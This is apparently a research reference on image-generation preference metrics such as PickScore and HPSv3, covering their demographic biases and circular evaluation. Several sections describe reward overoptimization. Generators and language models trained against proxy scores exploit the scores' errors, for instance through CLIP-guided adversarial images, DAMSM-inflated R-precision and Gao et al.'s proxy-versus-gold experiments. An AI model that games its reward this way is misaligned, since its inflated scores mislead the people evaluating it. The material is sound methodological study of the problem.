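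Kirstain and colleagues also tested how well PickScore selects the best image from a set. This evidence depends less on the app's users because experts made the judgments. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers generated 100 images with Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a model whose images were also in PickScore's training data. They used five random seeds and 20 templates that added phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. The experts preferred PickScore's highest-scoring image to CLIP-H's 71.3 percent of the time, to an aesthetics predictor's 85.1 percent of the time, and to a random image made from the plain prompt 71.4 percent of the time.

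### Why FID ranked the models backwards

In 2023, Kirstain and colleagues compared PickScore and FID with expert rankings of images generated from 100 COCO captions. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, each at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9, and experts ranked the nine images for each caption. The researchers then calculated how often each configuration beat the others according to the experts, PickScore and FID. The correlation with the experts' results was 0.917 for PickScore and −0.900 for FID.

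FID ignores the prompt, so the team would have expected a correlation near zero. They suggest the guidance scale explains the reversal. Strong guidance produces vivid images, which people usually prefer. In the app's data on one Stable Diffusion XL variant, images made at a scale of 9 usually beat those made at 3. But vivid images resemble COCO's everyday photographs less, so FID gets worse. Strong guidance also reduces variety. FID penalises this, but the experts could not notice it because they saw only one image per configuration for each caption.

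This explanation is plausible, and it limits what we can conclude from the experiment. If guidance mostly determined both rankings, the nine configurations amount to one comparison of guidance scales, repeated with three generators. The result is strong evidence against using FID to choose a guidance scale, but much weaker evidence about how FID ranks different generators at the same scale. The correlation of −0.900 doesn't mean that a worse FID is generally a good sign.

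PickScore's 0.917 on COCO captions is more impressive than its results on the app's own data, because the captions are unlike the prompts it was trained on. However, its training data included images from two of the three generators.

### Attractive images and faithful ones

Kirstain and colleagues noticed that when PickScore and CLIP-H disagreed, PickScore often chose the more attractive image, sometimes at the expense of matching the prompt. In the best-of-100 test, its choice had a higher aesthetics score than CLIP-H's for 68.5 percent of prompts. Ban and colleagues describe PickScore as mainly a measure of aesthetic appeal. They attribute this to the open-ended nature of the users' choices and to CLIP's separate encoders, which are poor at checking how the parts of a scene fit together.

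A perfect model of human preference would have some of the same bias, because people also trade accuracy for looks. Ban and colleagues ranked eleven image systems by how well they followed long prompts, then compared that ranking with the Arena leaderboard. Recraft V4 followed prompts better than HunyuanImage 3.0 (fourth of the eleven versus tenth) but was lower on the leaderboard (29th versus 15th). Across all eleven systems, the two orders have a rank correlation of about 0.64, so the researchers are slightly too harsh in calling the public ranking a weak proxy for faithfulness.

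For the prompt "a red cube left of a blue sphere", PickScore may give a beautiful picture with the colours swapped a higher score than a plain one with the correct colours. Many users might make the same choice, so PickScore is a poor substitute for checking whether an image matches its prompt.

### Whose taste the score represents

A single score cannot reflect differences in taste between users. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, measured the resulting loss of accuracy using choices by 631 Pick-a-Pic users. They trained a network to rate each image on 50 visual dimensions, condensed from about 500 attributes of style, colour, mood and composition. A user's score for an image is a weighted sum of these ratings, with weights fitted to that user's earlier choices. For users with 31 to 60 earlier choices, personal weights predicted 77.1 percent of new choices correctly,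 compared with 69.3 percent for one set of weights shared by all users.

Some of the errors in a score like PickScore are therefore real disagreements between people, which more data cannot remove from a single score for everyone. The remaining 23 percent could reflect careless clicks, a changeable mood or dimensions the method missed.

One group's preferences may also be a poor guide to another's. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) compared preference models with human ratings of Southeast Asian images. ImageReward gave the higher score to the image that people had rated higher in only 39.4 percent of pairs, UnifiedReward in 44.2 percent and VisionReward in 46.6 percent. Random choice would give 50 percent. The study didn't test PickScore, but the users whose preferences it learned from came from social media, and nothing suggests that they represented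 the world's population any better.

### The demographic audit of April 2026

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined whether PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, CLIP, VQAScore and an aesthetics predictor respond to the sex and race of the people in a picture.

The researchers' first experiments optimised images to reveal the scores' tendencies. They left the generator unchanged and adjusted its starting noise over 100 steps, each time in the direction that raised the score. They used three fast generators, SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. The prompts asked for a full-body photo of a person of a stated sex, and often specified an ethnicity and an everyday activity such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. An image classifier then flagged sexual or otherwise unsafe content, and a second program measured how much of the visible person was bare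 skin.

PickScore raised both the share of flagged images and the amount of bare skin more than any other score did. The flagged share rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. None of the prompts asked for this. In some examples, people lose their clothes during the optimisation.

The Pick-a-Pic data is a likely source of the effect. Kirstain and colleagues filtered prompts with a list of sexual phrases but acknowledged that some explicit images remained, and the audit cites an earlier study that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. This is still an inference, because the audit did not trace the effect to particular training examples.

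Another experiment tested whether optimisation changes the apparent race or gender of the person in a picture. The researchers searched for starting noise that would produce a particular kind of person, such as a Black female doctor, from the neutral prompt "photo of a doctor". They then raised each score as before, keeping the same prompt. To classify the person before and after optimisation, they compared the picture's CLIP embedding with average embeddings of images of real people who had stated their own race and gender.

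When the researchers raised the images' HPSv2 scores, 89.2 percent of those that had started as non-White ended up classified as White. The figure was 76.1 percent for ImageReward and 36.2 percent for CLIP, while images that had started as White almost always stayed White. Raising the ImageReward score also turned more than 39 percent of women into men, and raising the CLIP score did the same to more than 26 percent. When the researchers lowered the scores instead, non-White people mostly remained non-White.

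CLIP is an imperfect measure here because HPSv2 is a version of CLIP. Raising the HPSv2 score could shift the CLIP embedding more than it changes the person's appearance. This can't explain the whole effect, because ImageReward is built on a different network, BLIP, and the example images show visible changes.

The audit's other half scored existing images without changing them. It used sets of pictures that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person, and fitted a regression to see how much each trait affected the score. Prompts about occupations produced the largest differences. Pictures of men tended to score higher for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States, and pictures of women for jobs that mostly women hold. Men also scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, but women did not have the same advantage in mostly male ones. The effect was weaker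 in pictures that showed uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because these gave more evidence about the job.

HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest on average, even when the prompt was a negative word such as "dishonest". PickScore, CLIP and VQAScore had smaller racial differences. Unlike the other metrics, VQAScore ranked pictures of White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones.

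Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the matched pictures also differ in small ways, such as earrings or background, and that their methods assign race and gender by appearance alone. Their optimisation results come from a single technique and from generators that produce an image in one step. Optimisation also exaggerates a score's biases, because it pursues any feature that raises the score, even slightly. The audit reports the differences on unaltered images in standardised units, so it doesn't show how many PickScore points a person's race or gender adds or removes. It also doesn't show whether such differences have ever changed a published ranking. They could matter when two models differ by 0.1 or 0.2 points and one of them draws more varied people.

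### ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3

The main alternatives to PickScore differ in who made the choices and which network was trained on them. ImageReward used paid annotators, who rated each image for prompt match, realism and harmlessness before ranking the images for a prompt. For HPSv2, annotators ranked groups of images from about ten sources and were told to put image quality ahead of prompt match. This instruction alone could make two preference models rate a beautiful image differently when it lacks an object the prompt asked for.

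In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) tried to correct two weaknesses of earlier models, which relied on old images and small networks. Their new dataset, HPDv3, includes output from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, as well as 57,759 high-quality photographs as examples of very good images. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair of images, except for pairs where the choices came from users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Instead of CLIP, they fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. HPSv3 also estimates the uncertainty of each score, so it can be less confident about which image people will prefer when the scores are uncertain.

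The table shows how often each model picks the preferred image, in percent. The first three test columns come from Ma and colleagues. The last comes from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) and uses newer images from the MMRB2 benchmark.

| Model | Human comparisons used in training | Starting network | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv3 test | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 137,000 | BLIP | 65.1 | 61.1 | 58.6 | 53.0 |
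| PickScore | 584,000 | CLIP-H | 61.6 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 57.4 |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 | CLIP | 65.7 | 63.8 | 65.3 | – |
| HPSv3 | 1.5 million | Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.8 | 72.8 | 76.9 | 59.4 |

ImageReward and PickScore do much better on their own test sets than on each other's. HPSv3 does best in every column, but its lead is largest on its own data. The Pick-a-Pic figures for ImageReward and PickScore match those from 2023, which were calculated with half points for ties, so that column may not be comparable with the others.

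Newer data alone did not help. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP-H in the same way as HPSv3, it reached only 63.5 percent on the HPDv3 test, slightly below PickScore, which had not been trained on such images. A vision-language model with two billion parameters reached 66.3 percent, and one with seven billion reached 76.9 percent. The team used the same training settings for every model, which may not have suited CLIP. Even so, the size of the network seems to have mattered at least as much as the age of the data. Predicting uncertainty added only 0.6 points on this test.

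Accuracy also doesn't measure how clearly a model separates two images. *MJ-Bench* (2024) found that HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, was right more often than PickScore in one comparison, but many of its correct answers had only a small gap between the two images' scores. When the benchmark counted only answers with a clear gap, HPSv2.1's accuracy fell sharply, while PickScore's held up better.

### Preference models that write their verdicts

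Other developers keep the vision-language model's ability to generate text. UnifiedReward, for example, gives its rating of an image in words. According to *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), UnifiedReward was trained on several tasks at once, including judging images and videos and answering questions about them. The paper introduces UnifiedReward-Think, which writes out its reasoning before giving its judgment.

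*RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the criteria depend on the prompt. Its model reads the prompt and both images, writes a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1, and gives each image from 0 to 4 points on every criterion. The image with the higher weighted total wins. For the cube and the sphere, it might give a weight of 0.6 to colours and positions and 0.4 to finish. A plain but correct picture with 4 points for colours and positions and 2 for finish would total 3.2. A polished picture with the colours swapped, with 1 and 4 points, would total 2.2. A reader can see from the weights and points why the first picture won, which PickScore's single number doesn't show.

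Models that score higher on visual understanding do not necessarily predict human preferences better. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) tested models on visual understanding and on predicting human choices from ImageReward's dataset. UnifiedReward averaged 77.2 percent on understanding but predicted only 60.0 percent of the choices. VQAScore, which is not trained on preferences, scored 79.2 and 56.8 percent. In the table above, PickScore predicts 61.6 percent of choices from the same source with a far smaller network.

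### Tests on newer images

Image generators have improved greatly since PickScore's training data were collected, and the hardest test of its current value is *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2). Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,000 pairs of images for it from generators such as GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4, FLUX and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Three professional annotators judged each pair without knowing which model had made which image. The team kept only pairs with a clear human preference, and agreement between annotators was 95.3 percent.

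PickScore chose the preferred image in 57.4 percent of these pairs, according to both *AutoRubric-T2I* and *VIEScore2* (2026). With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about three points, so PickScore is better than random guessing, but not by much. Newer preference models scored only slightly higher, with HPSv3 at 59.4 percent and UnifiedReward at 59.8, and neither lead is large enough to rule out chance.

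PickScore is less outdated than these figures suggest, because MMRB2 is difficult by design. Before showing any pairs to annotators, Hu and colleagues had nine vision-language models judge them and discarded the pairs on which almost all the models agreed. Such easy pairs are common in ordinary use, and PickScore would probably get most of them right.

General vision-language models now do much better, without special training on image preferences. On MMRB2, Gemini 3 Pro reached 74.4 percent and GPT-5 reached 70.5 percent. This lead is recent. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward agreed with people's overall judgments better than Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini did, although GPT-4o did better than all of them.

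Part of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5's advantage over PickScore may come from seeing both images at once, since PickScore has to score each image alone. When *VIEScore2* used separate scores for each image, GPT-5.6-terra, a 2026 model, reached only 61.4 percent on the same pairs. This evidence is only suggestive because the models and instructions differed. If seeing both images does help, a small preference model would be at less of a disadvantage when an evaluator needs a score for every image, as in best-of-N selection.

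PickScore has ranked whole models better than its accuracy on difficult pairs suggests. Ma and colleagues ranked eleven generators, from Stable Diffusion 2.0 to FLUX.1-dev, and found a rank correlation with human judgments of 0.81 for PickScore, 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.94 for HPSv3. The generators varied widely in quality, which makes ranking easier, and PickScore had trouble ranking those in the middle. Ma and colleagues also built HPSv3 and took the test prompts from its dataset, and HPSv3 did far worse in the Tencent comparison described earlier.

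## The argument against judging a model by the score it was trained on

Developers can train a model to raise its PickScore, or keep only the images with the highest PickScore, and then present the higher score as evidence that the images have improved. This is circular evaluation. The main objection is that the score's errors contribute to the rise, so the images may have improved much less than the score suggests.

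### What counts as circular

An evaluation is circular when developers optimise a score, through training, image selection or tuning, and then report the same score as evidence of quality. It is not circular to train a model on PickScore and have people judge the results, or to report PickScore when nobody used it to develop the model. Trying ten guidance scales and reporting the highest resulting CLIPScore is also circular, although it optimises the score only slightly.

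Three other faults can look similar but have different remedies. A team may test a model on the prompts it was trained on, where it could do better than on new ones. Testing on new prompts fixes this. A team may also choose a poor metric. CLIPScore is a poor check of the number of objects whether or not anyone trained on it, and even an excellent metric is circular if it judges a model that was trained on it. Finally, a team may compute many metrics and publish only the one that improved. Unlike optimising a score, this changes only what readers see, not the images. With ten independent metrics, each with a 5 percent chance of a false improvement, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. Naming the metrics in advance prevents this selective reporting.

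Testing on new prompts does not remove the circularity, because many of a score's errors are the same for every prompt. If a preference model overrates saturated colour, a generator trained on it can learn to saturate all its pictures, and the generator's score will then rise on new prompts too.

### The argument in four steps

1. A score equals an image's quality plus an error. Quality means whatever the evaluator wants to measure, such as the match with the prompt. The error is everything else that moves the score, including lasting tendencies such as a bonus for saturated colour.
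2. Optimisation raises the sum of the two, so it favours images with large positive errors as well as images of high quality.
3. The rise in the score therefore overstates the gain in quality.
4. If another judge's errors are unrelated to those of the training score, its score does not inherit the overstatement.

Best-of-N selection makes the size of the effect easy to calculate. Suppose that quality Q and error E vary independently among the images for a prompt, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The training score is

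S = Q + E,

which has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping the image with the highest score out of 100 therefore raises the training score by 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Since Q and E have the same distribution and count equally in the sum, each supplies half of the rise. The chosen image's quality is 1.77 above average, and the other 1.77 is error.

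Now let a separate judge score the chosen image as J = Q + E′, where E′ also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If E′ is unrelated to E, selection leaves its average at 0. The judge's score then rises by 1.77, which is the true gain. If the two errors have a correlation of r, the average of E′ becomes r × 1.77, and the judge's score rises by

1.77 × (1 + r).

A correlation of 0.5 gives a rise of 2.66. At a correlation of 1, the judge is no better than the training score, and the rise is 3.55 again.

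The overstatement also grows with the size of the training score's errors. If the error E has a standard deviation of s, the score rises 1 + s² times as much as quality does, which is 1.25 times for s = 0.5 and five times for s = 2.

### What the calculation leaves out

The example uses the same units for quality and both scores, but real scores have no common unit, so subtracting a gain in VQAScore from a gain in PickScore doesn't measure error. Evaluators can only compare the scores' directions of change, rankings or win rates.

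Best-of-N selection can only choose among images the model already makes, while training can lead to images the original model would almost never have produced. The training score may be much less accurate on such images.

In the calculation, quality always rises with more selection, but in practice it can fall. Suppose one image in 1,000 has the prompt printed across it, which adds 12 to the error and subtracts 2 from the quality. If everything else stays the same, the averages are as follows.

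| Images to choose from | Change in training score | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| 100 | +4.2 | +1.4 |
| 1,000 | +8.3 | −0.3 |

The chance that at least one candidate has the printed text is only 1 percent with ten candidates but 63 percent with 1,000, and an image with the text nearly always gets the highest score. The training score can't be used to detect the resulting drop in quality, because it rises fastest just when quality drops. A judge whose score does not respond to printed text would show the drop.

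### Proxy and gold scores

Researchers who train language models had already measured this pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a reward model, a network that scores answers, and called its score the gold score. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its preferences, then optimised language models to raise a proxy's score while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

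They fitted the gain in the gold score with two formulas:

best-of-N selection: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original model's, and the constants α and β differ between the methods. With best-of-N selection, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and further selection reduces it. Reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-N selection, both to raise the gold score and to pass its peak, but the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for the two methods. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same.

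The gold score is correct by definition in this design, because the proxies learn to predict the gold model's preferences. A falling gold score therefore shows that the proxy has failed. The experiment can't show how well the gold score matches human opinion, but researchers can get as many consistent judgments as they need. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

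### R-precision and the DAMSM encoders

An early case of circular evaluation in text-to-image research began with Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *AttnGAN*. A GAN trains its generator against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. Xu and colleagues added another training signal from a pair of encoders called the Deep Attentional Multimodal Similarity Model, or DAMSM. Like CLIP, DAMSM learned from real captioned images. The generator's loss was

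L = L_GAN + λ × L_DAMSM,

where λ sets the weight of the caption match. L_DAMSM is small when an image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch.

The AttnGAN paper also introduced R-precision to measure how well images match their captions. For each generated image, the true caption and 99 random ones are ranked by their similarity to the image. R-precision is the share of images whose true caption comes first, so guessing would give 1 percent. The similarities are computed with the DAMSM encoders, which were also used to train the generator on a similar matching task with fewer captions.

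When Xu and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 10 on a dataset of birds, R-precision rose from 16.55 to 63.87 percent. They tested on captions that the generator had not seen in training, so the test prompts were not the problem. They took the rise as evidence that the images matched their captions better. That was probably true to some extent, but R-precision could not measure how much better.

*Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter, 2019) scored real photographs from COCO in the same way. The photographs reached 68.58 percent, lower than three models whose pictures no one would mistake for photographs: AttnGAN (83.80), the paper's own OP-GAN (89.01) and DM-GAN (91.87).

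The researchers suspected that the generators had overfitted to the encoders, probably by exaggerating the colors a caption suggests. Images tended to be very white when the caption mentioned snow, very blue for a beach and very green for grass. A white picture fits "a person stands on a snowy hill" better than it fits 99 random captions, most of which don't mention snow. A real photograph may score lower if the person covers much of the snow.

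An object detector not used in training gave a very different result. It found the object named in the caption in 75 percent of real photographs, averaged over the types of object, but in only 26 percent of AttnGAN's images, 33 percent of DM-GAN's and 36 percent of OP-GAN's. In 10,000 human judgments comparing five models, people chose OP-GAN's image as the best match for the caption 25.2 percent of the time and DM-GAN's 22.4 percent. The detector also ranked OP-GAN above DM-GAN, while R-precision ranked DM-GAN higher. Hinz and colleagues designed both the detector-based metric and OP-GAN, but the human votes support their conclusion.

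### Grading with a separate encoder

*Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), which introduced XMC-GAN, recomputed R-precision with an encoder trained on a different set of captioned images.

| Images | R-precision with DAMSM | R-precision with the separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Real COCO photographs | 68.58 | 69.36 |
| OP-GAN | 89.01 | 49.80 |

With the separate encoder, OP-GAN's score fell by 39 points, from well above the photographs' score to well below it. The photographs scored almost the same with both encoders, so the separate encoder did not simply give all images lower scores.

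A higher score than real photographs is a warning sign of circular evaluation, but it doesn't prove it. XMC-GAN scored 71.00 with the separate encoder, slightly above the photographs. A generated image that shows only what the caption mentions could legitimately match the caption better than a photograph that also shows many other things. People also ranked XMC-GAN's images best for caption match in 74.1 percent of comparisons among four models, while OP-GAN's came first in 9.7 percent.

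In *Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Park, Azadi and colleagues (2021) proposed using CLIP as the separate encoder. Their CLIP-R-Precision keeps the retrieval test but replaces DAMSM with a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the dataset. They compared two models trained with DAMSM (DM-GAN and ControlGAN) with one trained without it (DF-GAN). The table gives results for two of their test sets, which use familiar combinations of words.

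| Model | Trained with DAMSM | Birds: DAMSM | Birds: CLIP | Flowers: DAMSM | Flowers: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM-GAN | Yes | 64.59 | 53.52 | 61.19 | 49.07 |
| ControlGAN | Yes | 56.35 | 39.48 | 56.06 | 33.18 |
| DF-GAN | No | 32.83 | 29.12 | 41.52 | 43.54 |

On birds, switching the encoder from DAMSM to CLIP lowered DM-GAN's score by 11 points, ControlGAN's by 17 and DF-GAN's by only 4. The ranking stayed the same, so the circular DAMSM score had mostly inflated the gaps. On flowers the ranking changed, because ControlGAN led DF-GAN by 14.5 points with DAMSM but trailed it by 10.4 with CLIP. CLIP was also better than DAMSM at matching real images with their captions, so a weaker encoder can't explain the lower scores.

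Later developers could still train with DAMSM and use a different model as the judge. *DSE-GAN* (Huang, Mao and colleagues, 2022) kept DAMSM in its training loss but computed R-precision with a fine-tuned CLIP that played no part in training. With CLIP as the judge, AttnGAN scored 55.13 on COCO and DM-GAN scored 71.08, both far below their DAMSM-based scores.

### CLIP guidance in GLIDE

A program can also optimise an image for CLIP while generating it. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of strengthening the prompt's influence. CLIP guidance adjusts the image at each denoising step in the direction that most increases the dot product of its CLIP embedding with the prompt's. Classifier-free guidance, described at the start of this reference, uses only the model's own predictions.

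As the researchers strengthened each kind of guidance, CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did at a similar FID. They suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples, images with features that raise a network's score without improving the match people see. To check, they asked people which of two images better matched the caption and which looked more photorealistic. For each method, they used the guidance scale that had done best in earlier human tests. The table gives the Elo ratings.

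| Method | Caption match | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |

By the Elo formula, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance in about 62 percent of votes on caption match and 71 percent on photorealism. CLIP guidance would beat unguided images in about 69 percent of votes on caption match. The CLIP score correctly ranked CLIP guidance above no guidance, but it also ranked it above classifier-free guidance, which voters preferred.

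Two details limit the comparison. The researchers measured the CLIP scores on images of 64 by 64 pixels over a range of guidance scales, while people judged images of 256 by 256 pixels at one scale per method. The guide and the judge were also different CLIP models. Nichol and colleagues trained the guide themselves to read noisy images, and computed the reported score with a smaller public version. The evaluation was therefore not strictly circular, but the two models probably shared many errors. Using different weights is evidently not enough to make a judge independent.

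### If the training score is the best measure available

Developers usually train on the most accurate score they can find, so replacing it with a less accurate judge may seem to make the evaluation worse.

A score can be the best available on ordinary images and still be badly wrong about images chosen for having a high score, as the calculation with 100 images shows. The training score picks the better of two ordinary images 75 percent of the time. Suppose the only other judge makes errors that are unrelated to the training score's and three times as large, so it picks the better image only 60 percent of the time. An evaluator uses each judge to compare selected images with unselected ones on 1,000 prompts. The estimated gain is 3.55, give or take 0.10, with the training score and 1.77, give or take 0.27, with the weaker judge. The true gain is 1.77.

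More prompts reduce the weaker judge's noise but do not reduce the training score's overstatement. The noise matters more when the true gain is small. If the developer keeps the better of only two images, quality rises by 0.40. With 100 prompts, the weaker judge's margin of error is 0.87, so it will often miss the gain. The evaluator then needs more prompts or a better judge, and should not conclude from the uncertain result that nothing improved.

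Metrics used as judges can be this weak in practice. Park and colleagues showed people images made by DM-GAN, each with two captions that differed in a few adjectives, and asked which caption fitted better. CLIP agreed with people in 52 to 65 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, and DAMSM in 48 to 55 percent. Individual people agreed with the rest of the group in 69 to 82 percent of cases. CLIP was clearly better than DAMSM only for flower colours. The reason to use CLIP as a judge in that study is therefore more its separation from DM-GAN's training than its accuracy.

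The argument also assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the training score's. If the judge is weak and makes similar errors, human ratings may be the only satisfactory check.

### When an outside score does not rise

If a model's training score improves but another judge's score stays the same, the improvement may reflect an error in the training score, or the judge may measure something else. When Xu and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 5 on the bird images, R-precision rose from 34.96 to 58.65 percent while the Inception Score stayed at 4.35. The unchanged Inception Score is not evidence against the gain in caption match, because the Inception Score does not use the caption.

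A higher score can mislead even when the model was not trained on that score. *Layout-Bridging Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Liang, Pei and Lu, 2022) reports that AttnGAN's Inception Score on COCO was 23.61 with DAMSM training and 12.22 without it. DAMSM's image encoder uses the same Inception-v3 network as the Inception Score, and the researchers thought almost all the models they inspected made worse images with DAMSM than without it.

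Even a direct disagreement between a metric and people can be hard to interpret. In the same study, CLIP-based R-precision was 53.36 for AttnGAN and 39.06 for DF-GAN, but people chose DF-GAN's image as the best about three times as often. They were judging layout as well as the match with the text, so the CLIP-based ranking may have been correct for text match alone. The study was also small, with 50 captions and 50 participants.

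Evaluators can reduce this ambiguity by testing the judge first. If training is meant to make a model draw the correct number of objects, they can collect unoptimised images, some with the right count and some with the wrong one, and check that the judge scores the right ones higher. A flat result from a judge that passes this test is much stronger evidence than one from an untested judge. The GLIDE comparison is convincing for a similar reason, because people judged how well the images matched the caption, which is what the CLIP score was supposed to measure.

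### Light optimisation

Optimising a score only slightly often does no harm and can help. When Nichol and colleagues compared GLIDE with DALL-E at one of DALL-E's settings, people preferred GLIDE on caption match 80 percent of the time. GLIDE's share fell to 69 percent when CLIP selected the best of DALL-E's images, so the selection improved caption match as judged by people. It did not improve photorealism, where GLIDE's share rose from 84 to 87 percent.

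Light optimisation also reduces the overstatement, but not its share of the rise in score. In the simple model, keeping the better of two images raises the score by 0.80 and quality by 0.40, so half of the rise is error. This can reverse a close ranking. Suppose model A's images are better than model B's by 0.60 on average, and only B's developers keep the better of two. B's quality is then still 0.20 below A's, but its score is 0.20 above. Readers can ignore the effect only when it is small compared with the reported difference.

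Real scores may behave better or worse than this. Optimisation has little to exploit if the score's error is nearly the same for every image a model can make. If the error is very large for a few images, as in the example with printed text, light selection will rarely find them, but long training might.

### What the training score can show

A higher training score is good evidence that the optimisation worked. If a developer trains on PickScore and the model's PickScore doesn't rise, the code, the settings or the method has probably failed. If the score also rises on new prompts, the model has learned something that carries over from the training prompts. Developers can also use the score to compare which of two training methods raises it faster with the same amount of computation.

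Developers can report the training score without circularity if they present it as a measure of the optimisation and use another judge for quality. AttnGAN's R-precision rose from 16.55 to 63.87 percent, which shows that the extra loss strongly affected the generator. Measuring how much better the generated birds matched their captions would require human raters or an encoder that was not used in training.

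## Experiments in which the training score and other scores diverge

If part of a rise in a training score is error, scores not used in training should rise less, stay flat or fall. Several teams have tested this by scoring the same images with both kinds of metric. Most of them trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), an open model from Stability AI. Almost all the other scores are automatic, and several come from preference models much like PickScore, so a rise in them is weaker evidence of better images than human votes would be.

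### How Flow-GRPO learns from a score

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted a reinforcement-learning method for language models to image generators. For each prompt, the program generates a group of 24 images, scores them and computes each image's advantage,

A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

In a group of four images with scores of 21, 22, 22 and 23, the advantages would be −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The program adjusts the network to make the denoising steps that produced the best image more likely and those that produced the worst less likely. The method needs only a number for each image, so it works as well with an object detector as with PickScore.

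In SD3.5-M, a flow-matching model related to diffusion models, the starting noise fully determines the picture, so there are normally no step probabilities to adjust. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step, with a correction that leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. They train on rough images made in 10 steps, which are good enough for comparisons within a group, and test with the usual 40.

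A drift penalty can keep the model close to its starting point by subtracting β × D from the training objective, where D is the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. At each denoising step, D is proportional to the squared difference between the two networks' predictions.

### Training with and without a drift penalty

Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M separately on three scores: GenEval's detector-based check, a measure of how accurately the picture reproduced a piece of text, based on the number of wrong characters, and PickScore. The table gives the training score on test prompts, followed by four outside scores on DrawBench. The aesthetic score is a CLIP-based predictor of beauty, and DeQA is a vision-language model that rates distortions and damaged texture.

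| Trained on | Drift penalty | Training score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
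| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

The two GenEval runs have the same training score, 0.95, but the model trained without the penalty is clearly damaged, with all four outside scores below those of the original model. With the penalty, ImageReward and UnifiedReward rose, and the other two scores fell only slightly. The runs on text accuracy show a similar pattern.

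Much of the GenEval gain is real. Liu and colleagues also tested the model on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relations, where its score rose from 0.285 to 0.545 for positions in the picture plane and from 0.593 to 0.675 for numbers of objects, but fell from 0.734 to 0.724 for texture. Their comparison with GPT-4o, which scores 0.84 on GenEval, is circular because their model was trained on GenEval's detector and GPT-4o presumably was not. GenEval also rejects many correct images from strong models.

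Training on PickScore raised every outside score, with or without the penalty. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overlap between PickScore and the other metrics. They also found that, without the penalty, the model's pictures converged on a single style and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. None of the scores in the table can detect either change.

### GRPO-Guard and its composite score

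Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, trained without a drift penalty and traced part of the damage to a faulty safeguard. Flow-GRPO compares the probability of each denoising step under the new network with its probability under the old one. When that ratio rises slightly above 1 for a good image, the program is supposed to stop reinforcing the step. But in flow-matching models the logarithm of the ratio contains the term

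−|Δ|² / (2s²),

where Δ is the change in the predicted step and s is the standard deviation of the added noise. This term is never positive, so it pulls the ratio below 1. In the team's measurements, steps behind good images never reached the limit, and the program kept reinforcing them. GRPO-Guard removes the term and evens out the size of the updates across denoising steps.

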